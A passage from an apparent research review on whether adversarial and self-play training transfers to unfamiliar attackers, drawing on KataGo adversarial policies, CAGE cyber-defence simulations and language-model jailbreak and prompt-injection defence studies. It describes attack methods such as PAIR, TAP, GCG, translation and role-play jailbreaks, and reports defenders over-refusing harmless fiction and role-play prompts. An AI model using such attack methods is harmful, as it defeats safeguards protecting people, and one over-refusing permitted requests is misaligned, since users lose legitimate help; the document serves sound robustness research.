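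Lanctot and colleagues' policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method extends this idea to games with too many strategies to list. Each strategy is a trained model, and reinforcement learning searches for an approximate best response. After each round, the experimenters run the new models against all the old ones and add the average results to a cross-evaluation matrix. They use this matrix to calculate how often each old model should appear as an opponent in the next round. They also give every model a minimum probability of appearing, because a player that faces only the equilibrium mixture learns nothing about opponents outside it.

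The researchers tested a faster, approximate version on laser tag, where it cut the proportional loss with unfamiliar partners from 34–72% to 5.5–15%. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% after training with three levels of opponents, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten, so going beyond five levels helped little.

Their results in a small poker game were more mixed. PSRO and its faster version won more against a fixed set of opponents than neural fictitious self-play, in which agents learn to respond to an average of their opponents' past play. But neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability, so an opponent trained to beat it would gain less. A player can therefore do better against the opponents in a matrix and still be more exploitable by an opponent outside it.

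Using PSRO for a language model would be difficult for two reasons. First, reinforcement learning may fail to find a successful attack that exists, so the process stops early and the developer mistakes the result for an equilibrium. Second, the equilibrium defender may be a mixture of several models, so the developer would have to run all of them and choose one at random for each conversation. Deploying only the newest model can lose some of the benefit. In laser tag, the newest agent alone did worse than the mixture with unfamiliar partners on two of the three maps, but better on the third.

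### The worst cell is only a lower bound

The true worst case for defender i is its highest attack success rate against any possible attacker:

W(i) = max M(i, a), over all attackers a.

A matrix includes only some of those attackers, so the highest true value in row i can't be greater than W(i), and adding a column can raise that value but never lower it. One high cell is therefore enough to show that a defender is weak. If the highest cell in a row is 24%, W(i) could be anywhere from 24% to 100%, leaving aside measurement error, so low cells can't show that a defender is safe, however many there are.

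How far the bound falls short depends partly on how well the attackers adapt. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) first tested its defenders on stored attacks written against other models. It then ran PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against each defender, and these attacks generally succeeded more often. Some of the increase may reflect access rather than adaptation, because GCG also needs access to the internals of the model it attacks.

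*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates prompt injections, optimizes its attacks against whatever defense a developer has deployed. If the developer retrains a detector on those attacks, the benchmark repeats the optimization against the new detector. *AutoDojo* didn't repeat its tests to estimate random variation, on the grounds that a single success already shows what an attacker can achieve.

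CaMeL and ROPE, the strongest defenses in those tests, restrict where an AI agent may get the inputs for its tools instead of trying to recognize malicious text. An injection therefore can't supply a forbidden input, however it is worded. This protection depends less on whether the developer tested the right attackers, but it covers only harms that the restrictions can block.

### Go as a test of self-play

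Most doubts about the theorem's assumptions don't apply to Go. The game is zero-sum, its rules determine the winner without a fallible judge, and an attacker may play any legal move. The main open question is whether self-play reaches an equilibrium. If it did, the resulting program would win at least half its games against any opponent, as long as they took turns playing black.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies but couldn't see the network's parameters. As the attacker improved, they trained it against stronger versions of KataGo and let KataGo search further ahead. They measured search in visits, roughly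 the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

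Next they trained a new attacker against the version with the rule. It exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo builds a ring of connected stones and fails to protect it from capture. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stayed above 99% until just before the capture. This cyclic attack also beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, where a single move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.

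The attacker beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but lost to human amateurs. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, at a level of play where some researchers had expected cycles to be rare.

Without further training, the attack also won some games against other programs, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A member of the team who is an expert Go player learned the method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The person adapted the strategy better than the program that discovered it, so a low success rate for a replayed or transferred attack does not rule out a weakness that people can exploit.

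KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed up by testing three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later KataGo networks trained on more of the cyclic positions, ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns learning, and built a new Go program on a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. The table also includes the two earlier defenses. More visits make a program harder to beat, so the rates in different rows aren't directly comparable.

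| Defense | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Defender's visits against the new attacker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rule against early passing | 0% | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Cyclic positions, May 2023 network | 0% | 47% | 4,096 |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Under 5% | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

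Every defense held up well against the earlier attacker and failed against a new one. Most of the new attackers used variations on the cyclic attack that a human could handle as easily as the original. One instead found a way to make KataGo give up two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from both kinds of attack to the training data. Another cyclic attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

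The nine rounds of training also produced a matrix of ten defenders and ten attackers, counting the original pair. With enough search, each defender usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. Its training data still included games from previous rounds, so it didn't forget old attacks and return to old weaknesses. But those games couldn't prepare it for variations that no opponent had yet found, and each new attacker could usually beat the latest defender.

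A low cell in the matrix can reflect a weak attacker rather than a strong defender. The defenders from rounds five, six and eight did unusually well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker, which had trained for longer, beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those defenders were no stronger than the last defender, and that the attackers from those rounds had got stuck during training.

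The defenses did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the ninth round won 42% even at 65,536 visits, but its training took 26% as much computing power as the defender's. Across the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders, so finding a new attack took much more computing than learning to resist a known one. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, and they propose trying faster attack methods and PSRO.

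In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, KataGo's developer gave a reason to expect slow progress. Cyclic positions rarely come up in self-play and vary in a huge number of ways, such as the size of the ring and the state of the stones inside it, so the program keeps many separate flaws. Each new attacker reveals only one or two of them, because it gains nothing by finding more once it has one that works.

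Later work has reported better results with different networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported that combining convolutional and transformer layers reduced the cyclic attack's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. However, the test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so the result covers only replayed attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program also looked resistant until they trained an attacker against it.

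KataGo began moving its main training run to transformers in August 2026, after all of these attacks, so the earlier win rates don't apply to its current networks. The new networks are stronger players, but their ratings don't measure resistance to new attackers. According to KataGo's training site, the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, with varied opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects.

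## Complete matrices from simulated computer networks

Researchers can easily fill in a whole cross-evaluation matrix on a simulated computer network. The attacker and the defender choose moves from a fixed list, and the simulator records which machines the attacker controls, so the experiments need no judge. The defenders in these studies are mostly neural networks trained with reinforcement learning, and the attackers are scripts or other trained models. Scores are usually negative, with 0 for a perfect defense. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below give points lost as positive numbers, so lower is better for the defender, as with ASR.

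### B-line and Meander

Much of this work uses the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions to build a defender for a simulated network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the challenges as focused on defenders that can counter numerous attackers. The network in the second challenge has user machines, enterprise servers and one critical operational server. The attacker starts on a user machine and can scan the network, break into other machines, gain higher privileges and disrupt the operational server. The defender receives unreliable alerts and can inspect a machine, remove malicious files, set up decoys or restore the machine to a clean state. It loses points for the attacker's access and for each restoration, so restoring machines indiscriminately hurts the defender, much as over-refusal hurts a language model.

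The simulation uses two scripted attackers. B-line knows the layout of the network and heads straight for the operational server. Meander has to discover the layout as it goes, and tries to take over each part of the network before moving to the next. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) report that over 100 turns, a defender that does nothing loses 1,134 points against B-line and 972 against Meander.

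Trained defenders greatly reduced those losses. The winner of the first challenge, described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lost 8.1 points to B-line and 4.6 to Meander over 100 turns. It combined one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a third that chose between them. Both scores are matched because the defender had trained against both attackers.

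### Swapping the two attackers

Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, trained one copy of a graph-based defender against B-line alone and another against Meander alone, then tested each against the other attacker. They didn't report how each copy scored against the attacker it was trained on. The closest comparison is a defender from Cardiff University that uses a separate model trained for each attacker, and whose design won the second challenge. The table also includes a version of the graph-based defender trained against both attackers, and Wolk and colleagues' figures for no defense.

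| Defender | Trained against | Loss to B-line | Loss to Meander |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Graph-based | Meander only | 15.9 | – |
| Graph-based | B-line only | – | 20.8 |
| Cardiff | Same attacker as in the test | **13.2** | **16.3** |
| Graph-based, another version | Both | 41.8 | 20.5 |
| None | – | 1,134 | 972 |

The unmatched defenders lost 2.7 and 4.5 points more than Cardiff's matched ones, a tiny difference compared with the losses without a defense. Training against Meander seems to have transferred slightly better than training against B-line, and the B-line defender's results also varied more from game to game. But the Cardiff defender has a different design, and design can matter more than the training attacker. The version in the fourth row had trained against B-line and still lost over twice as many points to B-line as the copy that had never trained against it. The experiment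 shows that resistance can carry over between these attackers, but it doesn't reliably measure the transfer gap.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) ran a similar test. Its defenders trained against one attacker did about as well against the unfamiliar attacker as a defender from Wolk and colleagues' study that had trained against both. This is a modest result, because that defender was the weakest of the six Wolk and colleagues entered in the competition. The defender trained only against Meander also did slightly worse against Meander than one trained against both, so training against the second attacker helped against the first.

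### A less efficient attacker can do more damage

Wolk and colleagues made a smaller change to the attacker. The standard Meander doesn't break into the same machine twice, even if the defender has restored it. Their randomized version can choose any machine it has discovered. It wastes turns on machines it already controls, but it also retakes machines it has lost, which never happened in the defenders' training. The table shows losses over 100 turns.

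| Defender | Loss to Meander | Loss to randomized Meander |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 972.4 | 794.0 |
| Simple restoration rule | 192.6 | 175.2 |
| Best ensemble | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Transfer learning | 18.2 | 24.7 |
| Single tuned model | 22.8 | 37.5 |
| Hierarchical model | 57.9 | 42.1 |

The new attacker was weaker than the original against an undefended network and the simple rule, but five of the six trained defenders lost more points to it. The exception was the hierarchical model, which had done worst against the original. Wolk and colleagues suggest that this model was less closely adapted to each attacker's behavior.

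Percentage increases overstate the failure. The best ensemble lost 38% more points, but its losses rose only from 2.0% to 3.4% of the damage an undefended network suffers. Small changes to the network did more harm, because these defenders had overfitted to the layout of one network far more than to the attackers. When the researchers swapped the names of two enterprise servers and changed their operating systems, that ensemble's total loss in the competition's games tripled, from 57 to 172 points. When Ramamurthy and Dhir merely shuffled the order of the machines in the Cardiff defender's input, its loss to B-line rose from 13 to 699.

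### Good matched results from a poor training partner

*Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) uses a more abstract game, played on an attack graph. The graph shows the steps an intruder can take and which further steps each one makes possible. The attacker tries to reach certain targets, called flags. The defender can block steps but loses points every turn for each active defense, so blocking everything immediately is a poor strategy.

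The researchers trained defenders against four attackers. One chose steps at random, and another had access to the whole graph and took the shortest path to each flag. A depth-first attacker followed one branch to its end before trying another, while a breadth-first attacker completed every step at one level before going deeper. They also used a mixture that picked one of the four for each game. They trained with three random seeds, tested over 500 games and made 10% of the alerts wrong.

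The defender trained against the breadth-first attacker had the best matched score (its score against the attacker it trained on), but did significantly worse against the others. The defender trained against the depth-first attacker had the worst matched score but did much better on average against unfamiliar attackers.

A plausible explanation is that a breadth-first intruder reaches deep targets late, so the defender learns to save money by waiting. That habit would fail against an intruder that goes straight down one branch. But an attacker that explores widely can still be useful for training. Meander also explores widely, and it seemed at least as useful as B-line. Whether the defender can safely wait depends on the network and the costs as well as the attacker's search pattern.

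Nyberg and Johnson tested a tripwire, a rule that blocks a step when an alert appears. The rule is the same for every attacker, so it transfers without any training, but learned defenders beat it in most of the tests with unreliable alerts. A small transfer gap is only valuable if the defender also performs well.

*The MAL Simulator* (2026), a later paper that also uses attack graphs, found that every defender did significantly worse against an attacker trained with reinforcement learning than against scripted attackers. The scripted attackers spread their attacks roughly evenly over the available paths, while the learned attacker preferred a path through software vulnerabilities, which was faster and triggered fewer alerts.

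### When several training attackers help

In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) varied the attacker's goal. One attacker imitated ransomware and tried to control 80% of a 50-machine network. The other imitated an advanced persistent threat (APT), a patient intruder that wants the data on one valuable machine. Both could make the same moves and learned by playing against the defender.

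The researchers trained one defender against each attacker and two against both, choosing an attacker at random for each training step. The alternating defender used a single policy, while the hierarchical defender had two policies and a manager that switched between them. Both did better on average than the defenders trained against a single attacker, even though they met each attacker only about half as often as its specialist did.

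The defenders won few games, which the average scores don't show. The hierarchical defender won 17.6% of its games and the alternating one 17.25%, a difference too small to rank them. No defender won more than 31% of its games against ransomware or more than 4.6% against the APT. The ranking also depended on the type of average. On the original scale, where higher is better, a win earned 5,000 points, so a few wins raised the mean considerably. The hierarchical defender had the highest mean, 383, but the alternating defender led with −326 when the top and bottom quarters of the scores were left out. Varied training prevented a bad failure against ransomware but didn't produce a strong defense against the APT.

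In *PoolFlip* (2025), defenders trained with a version of PSRO against a diverse pool of opponents transferred better to unseen opponents than defenders trained against a sequence of best responses. The latter defenders overfitted to particular opponents. The researchers caution that transfer works best when the new opponent falls within the range of strategies covered in training. Wolk and colleagues' defenders had trained against both B-line and Meander, but neither script retook lost machines, so that tactic was outside the range covered in their training.

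Training separate experts creates another weakness, because the system has to recognize which attacker it faces. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested Cardiff's defender against a slower version of Meander. The defender mistook it for B-line, chose the wrong expert and did very badly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) describes an attacker that would also be hard to recognize, because it starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of turns.

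Training against a variety of attackers doesn't always clearly help. In Nyberg and Johnson's study, defenders trained only against the breadth-first attacker did worse, but average results didn't differ significantly among the rest.

### Changing the attacker in CAGE 4

The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, has a larger network and a team of five defending agents. Its standard attacker is a script that chooses each move with fixed probabilities. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) tested four defenders trained against such scripts. The paper's own attacker uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to plan an attack from the logs of earlier games. A second model turns the plan into a program that plays against the defender. The researchers trained the planner separately against each defender, and did the same with a simpler attacker that learned its moves directly through reinforcement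 learning.

| Defender | Standard script | Simpler learned attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KEEP | **202** | 311 | 499 | 2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | **133** | 272 | 598 | 850 |
| H-MARL, second version | **941** | 315 | 1,701 | 2,242 |
| Decentralized agents | **171** | 262 | 436 | 1,717 |

The trained planner increased losses by an average of 628%, to about seven times their original level. But training alone doesn't guarantee a strong attacker. The simpler trained attacker did only a third as much damage to the second version of H-MARL as the standard script did.

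An attacker can do this much damage without a language model. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, using KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders with public code and trained models. They edited the standard script by hand to make an attacker they call Wrecker, which has the same moves but breaks into machines faster, disrupts them more often and returns to machines it already controls. Against Wrecker, KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 points and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843.

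Much of the increase in KEEP's loss came from that last habit. Changing only the move probabilities raised the loss to 317. When machines already under full control got 16% of the weight in choosing the next machine, the loss rose to 539. It rose to 773 at 32% and to the full 1,116 at Wrecker's 64%.

Poor transfer may not explain all of this sixfold increase, because Wrecker may also be harder for a defender that has trained against it. Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three runs, which reduced its average loss by only 26, 72 and 109 points. A rule given the exact list of compromised machines would have lost about 275 points, so perfect information would have prevented most of the damage, but the extra training prevented little of it. Against the version with a 32% weight, extra training made KEEP worse in two of three runs.

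### What a CAGE 4 score includes

The scores also depend on a one-point penalty for each restoration, which the benchmark's published reward tables omit. Rice and colleagues found that this penalty makes up 41% of the points KEEP loses against the standard attacker. It also accounts for 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from H-MARL, so most of the gap comes from how often each defender restores machines.

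The simulator also ignores any new action sent to an agent that is still carrying out its last one, but it still deducts points if the ignored action is a restoration. Both defenders normally check whether an agent is busy. Without that check, KEEP lost 100 more points and H-MARL 146 more, almost entirely from penalties for restorations that never happened. A new defender without the check could look much worse for reasons unrelated to its resistance to attacks.

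Chance also affects the scores. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and two tests of the same model on the same 100 starting conditions differed by up to 15 points, while less than 5 points separated the top two entries in the competition. Scores varied more between training runs. After repairing faults in KEEP's training software, Rice and colleagues trained it from scratch three times, and the resulting defenders lost 190, 219 and 317 points to the standard attacker. That spread is more than twice the gap between KEEP and H-MARL, but far too small to explain the increases under Wrecker or Trident's trained planner.

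### Attacks made of moves and attacks made of words

All these attackers choose from moves that the simulator's designers wrote. B-line and Meander differ mainly in the order and targets of their moves. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) adds new moves to the second CAGE challenge, including a denial-of-service attack and a stealthier way to break in. That is a harder test of generalization, but the researchers still had to define what each move does.

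Trident uses a language model only to write a program that makes the permitted moves. The defender never reads the model's text, so the attacker can't use wording to disguise its intent, as attackers can in a jailbreak or prompt injection. Good transfer between B-line and Meander is therefore weak evidence that a language model will resist an unfamiliar form of request.

The failures are more relevant because they occurred in easier conditions. The defenders faced a short list of possible moves, and their training reward came from the true state of the network instead of a fallible judge. Even so, a few changes to the standard attacker's behavior multiplied their losses.

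## Language-model experiments that change only the training attacker

In an ideal cross-evaluation matrix, copies of one model differ only in the attacker they trained against. Several recent language-model studies come close to this design, but most also change something else.

### Two defenders from one pipeline

*CHASE* has the cleanest comparison, between two defenders trained from Llama 3.1 8B with the same procedure and settings. One learned from attacks by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning, and the other from stored PAIR attacks.

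The trained attacker started as Hermes 4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and was given no examples of jailbreaks. It was instructed only to rewrite a harmful request while keeping the intent. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for drawing out a specific and convincing answer and one for how well that answer met the original request. The reward was high only if both scores were, so the attacker gained little by watering down a request until the target model would answer it.

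Each defender went through two stages of training. The first used reinforcement learning to reward refusals, with a bonus for explaining the refusal or suggesting something safer. After this stage, the defender that faced the trained attacker refused only 48% of the attacks in its training data. In the second stage, the researchers sampled many responses to each attack, kept the best refusal, and fine-tuned the defender on these refusals along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

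They measured harmfulness with a score called StrongREJECT instead of ASR:

SR = (1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The ratings c and s measure how convincing and how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and the most useful harmful answer scores 1. The table gives average scores on 200 harmful requests, 100 each from the public collections BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. The matched pairing is in bold.

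| Defender | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | PAP | Translation | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 0.667 | 0.538 | 0.564 | 0.559 | 0.066 | 0.479 |
| Trained on stored PAIR attacks | **0.138** | 0.478 | 0.457 | 0.535 | 0.103 | 0.342 |
| Trained on reinforcement-learned attacks | 0.508 | 0.270 | 0.216 | 0.270 | 0.097 | 0.272 |

Training on the reinforcement-learned attacks cut the mean score by 43.2%, and training on PAIR attacks cut it by 28.6%. The second figure overstates how well the PAIR-trained defender resists new attacks, because it includes the one attack that defender had trained on. On the four methods new to both defenders, training on the reinforcement-learned attacks cut the score by 51%, and training on PAIR attacks cut it by 9%.

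For the PAIR-trained defender, the score fell by 79% against PAIR but by only 11% against TAP. This is surprising because TAP refines its prompts much as PAIR does. The defender seems to have learned something specific to PAIR's prompts.

### Weak transfer to PAIR and to other languages

Apart from translation, the other defender did worst against PAIR, where its score fell by only 24%. The researchers attribute this to the fact that PAIR reads each refusal and rewrites its prompt, whereas their attacker wrote single messages without seeing replies. But TAP also revises its prompts in response to the defender, and the score against it fell by half.

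Even the 24% may overstate the improvement. On the JailbreakBench requests, the defender refused PAIR 11% of the time, the same as the untrained model. Its score fell only because its answers were less convincing or less specific. Its MT-Bench score also dropped, mostly in mathematics, science and the humanities, which suggests that some of the apparent safety may come from its answers getting worse overall.

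The same defender rarely refuses PAIR when PAIR can adapt its prompts, but none of the stored PAIR or GCG prompts supplied with JailbreakBench succeeded against it. A test that used only those prompts would have overstated its resistance to PAIR. Stored role-play templates written by people still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

The translation attack put the requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. On the BeaverTails requests, both defenders did slightly better than the untrained model. On JailbreakBench they did worse, with the score rising from 0.040 to 0.115 and 0.124. These scores are still low, but the refusal rate of the defender trained on attacks learned through reinforcement learning fell from 92% to 77%. Since both defenders got worse by about the same amount, the likely cause is the training they shared rather than the source of the attacks. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and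 Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that the benefit of simple defenses depended on both the language and the model.

*CHASE* then ran two more rounds, training the attacker against the improved defender each time. The mean score fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then to 0.115, and the score against PAIR fell to 0.248. The PAIR-trained defender had only one round of training, so these later gains don't show how much the source of the attacks matters.

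### What made the better attacks better

The experiment shows that the source of the attacks mattered, but the two sets of attacks differed in several ways. The reinforcement-learned attacker had practiced on the model the researchers were defending, and the researchers kept only its successful attacks. Those attacks may have been harder or more varied than the stored PAIR prompts. They may also have resembled the test attacks more closely, because the attacker settled on fictional scenes and role play, which many other jailbreak methods also use.

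Training an attacker with reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model trained against it will better resist other attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added injections from such an attacker to the training data of a small Qwen3 agent. Most of the new injections followed two templates. The attack success rate for one family of injections absent from training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

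He and colleagues present this as a failure to generalize, but their other figures are more favorable. Average ASR fell from 33.3% to 19.6% across all the unseen fixed attacks, and from 57.5% to 40.0% against an adaptive search method. The training helped against most attacks but made the model weaker against at least one family, a weakness the average doesn't show.

They also tested whether more varied attacks make a better defender. They rewarded one attacker only for succeeding and another also for using tactics unlike those it had already used. Every 50 steps, they trained a new defender on the latest attacks and tested it on ChatInject, a held-out attack. Without the reward for variety, ASR rose from 20% for the first defender to 25% for the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. The trends favor variety, but the best reported defender from each run had the same ASR, so the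 experiment doesn't show that the reward for variety produces a stronger defender.

In some experiments the training attack barely matters. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) adjusts a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different places in the text. Its researchers repeated the training with one kind of harmful prompt at a time:

| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected | Over-refusal |
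|---|---:|---:|
| Plain harmful requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 10.1% |

The defender in the first row had seen no jailbreaks. It may have succeeded because the base model could already recognize disguised harmful requests, and the training only made it act on that ability. But the rejection rates are averages over several attacks, so they could hide a weak result against one of them.

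*BASIS* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors that look for prompt injections in a model's internal activity. It trained a detector on each of six types of injection and tested each detector on all six. Every detector ranked all injected inputs above all clean ones. The detectors' confidence was also reasonable on types they hadn't been trained on. Their log-loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, was typically between 0.15 and 0.27 on those types, compared with 0.69 for a detector that always answers "50% likely". But all six attacks were fixed templates, and because every detector ranked the inputs perfectly, the test can't show which training attack is best.

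### A fixed set of attacks compared with self-play

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one version of Qwen2.5 14B against a fixed set of attacks and another through self-play, in which the attacks adapted to the defender. They also made a variant of each by adding supervised fine-tuning on 30,000 of the original model's own answers, to preserve conversational quality.

The table shows ASR on four collections of stored attacks. DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a set of role-play jailbreaks written by people. The last column shows the share of harmless but attack-like WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered.

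| Defender | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Fixed set | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 9.4% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 95.5% |
| Fixed set, added fine-tuning | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 98.8% |
| Self-play, added fine-tuning | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 8.0% | 96.9% |

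Without the added fine-tuning, self-play did better on all four collections. The defender trained on the fixed set quickly reached a nearly perfect training score but then did worse on outside tests. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the fixed attacks.

The fine-tuned versions are the more realistic choice for a developer, because without fine-tuning both defenders gave much worse everyday answers. Their win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from the original 37% to 23% for the fixed set and 21% for self-play. Fine-tuning brought them back to 36% and 38%, but it also reduced the advantage of self-play from 24 points to 13 on WildJailbreak and eliminated it on DAN.

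The adaptive attacker may not explain the whole gap. The self-play model also practices writing attacks, which might help it recognize them. Self-play gave the model about 50% more training examples and took 44–48% longer when neither version had the added fine-tuning. The training requests came from WildJailbreak, the collection on which self-play had its largest advantage.

Liu and colleagues also ran three attack methods directly against the fine-tuned self-play defenders. On the 14-billion-parameter model, PAIR's attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% and AutoDAN's from 17.0% to 10.5%. The rate for X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns, fell only from 76% to 66%. It fell from 88% to 80% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 88% to 62% on the smallest model. Training had covered only single messages, so it's not surprising that resistance carried over less well to longer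 conversations. The tests didn't include the defenders trained on a fixed set, so they don't show whether self-play transfers better than fixed-set training to attackers that adapt.

### Attackers that learn and larger attackers

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* isolates the effect of a learning attacker more closely. It trains a Qwen2.5 7B defender against a separate attacker model, using a method called AdvGame. In one version, the attacker learns to get past the defender. In the other, it learns only to format its prompts correctly, so it never gets better at attacking.

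| Attacker in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No adversarial training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Learns to attack | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Training against the learning attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and made almost no difference on HarmBench, compared with training against an attacker that learned only the format. Training against the format-only attacker produced 87% of the total improvement on WildJailbreak, 82% on DAN and 99% on HarmBench.

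Other choices in training had larger effects. Having the judge score each response separately, instead of comparing two and picking the better one, raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 30.8%. Generating the training examples with the latest version of each model, instead of a running average of recent versions, raised it to 49.5%. A developer could therefore choose a better attacker and still get a weaker defender because of an unrelated setting.

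The AdvGame defender also resisted some held-out attackers that adapted to it. PAIR's ASR fell from 45.0% to 7.2% and TAP's from 48.8% to 10.0%, reductions of about 80%. The training attacker's ASR fell by a similar proportion, from 55.6% to 11.3% with ten attempts per goal. GCG's fell less, from 61.6% to 25.3%. The researchers designed the training for attacks in readable language, which GCG doesn't produce. R2D2, the defender trained only on GCG, resisted PAIR and TAP poorly. Resistance seems to carry over more easily between attacks that produce similar text, although the *CHASE* defender trained on PAIR shows that it can fail to carry over even between two closely related methods.

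Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the size of the attacker. They trained Qwen2.5 7B against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Attacker in training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
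| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |

They conclude that a more capable attacker produces a more robust defender, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The largest difference is 10.5 points on WildJailbreak, where repeated runs of their full method had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more than twice as many harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, so greater caution may explain part of the lower attack success rate against it.

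The published scores of these methods are not a reliable basis for ranking them. Bullwinkel and colleagues place their results beside AdvGame's, but they copied the AdvGame figures from the original paper, and the two teams' measurements differ even for the untrained model. Its ASR on HarmBench was 18.8% in one study and 31.6% in the other. On XSTest, it answered 95.6% of harmless prompts in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study and 82.4% in the AdvGame study. The AdvGame defender's lower XSTest score, 81.2%, is close to that of its own starting model and doesn't indicate much added over-refusal.

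### Whether the defenders simply refuse more

Over-refusal could explain some of the transfer in these experiments. The better of the two *CHASE* defenders refused none of 100 ordinary requests but answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B answered 92.4% of them.

Its refusals followed a pattern. XSTest contains 25 harmless prompts of each type:

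| Type of harmless prompt | Answered |
|---|---:|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with two meanings | 44% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games and fiction | 8% |

The defender had become more likely to refuse requests framed as fiction or role play, the framings its training attacker used most. This can explain much of its success against AutoDAN, TAP and PAP even if it did not get better at recognizing harmful intent. Consistent with this explanation, training roughly halved both the number of harmless XSTest prompts it answered and its harmfulness score on the four attacks that were new to both defenders.

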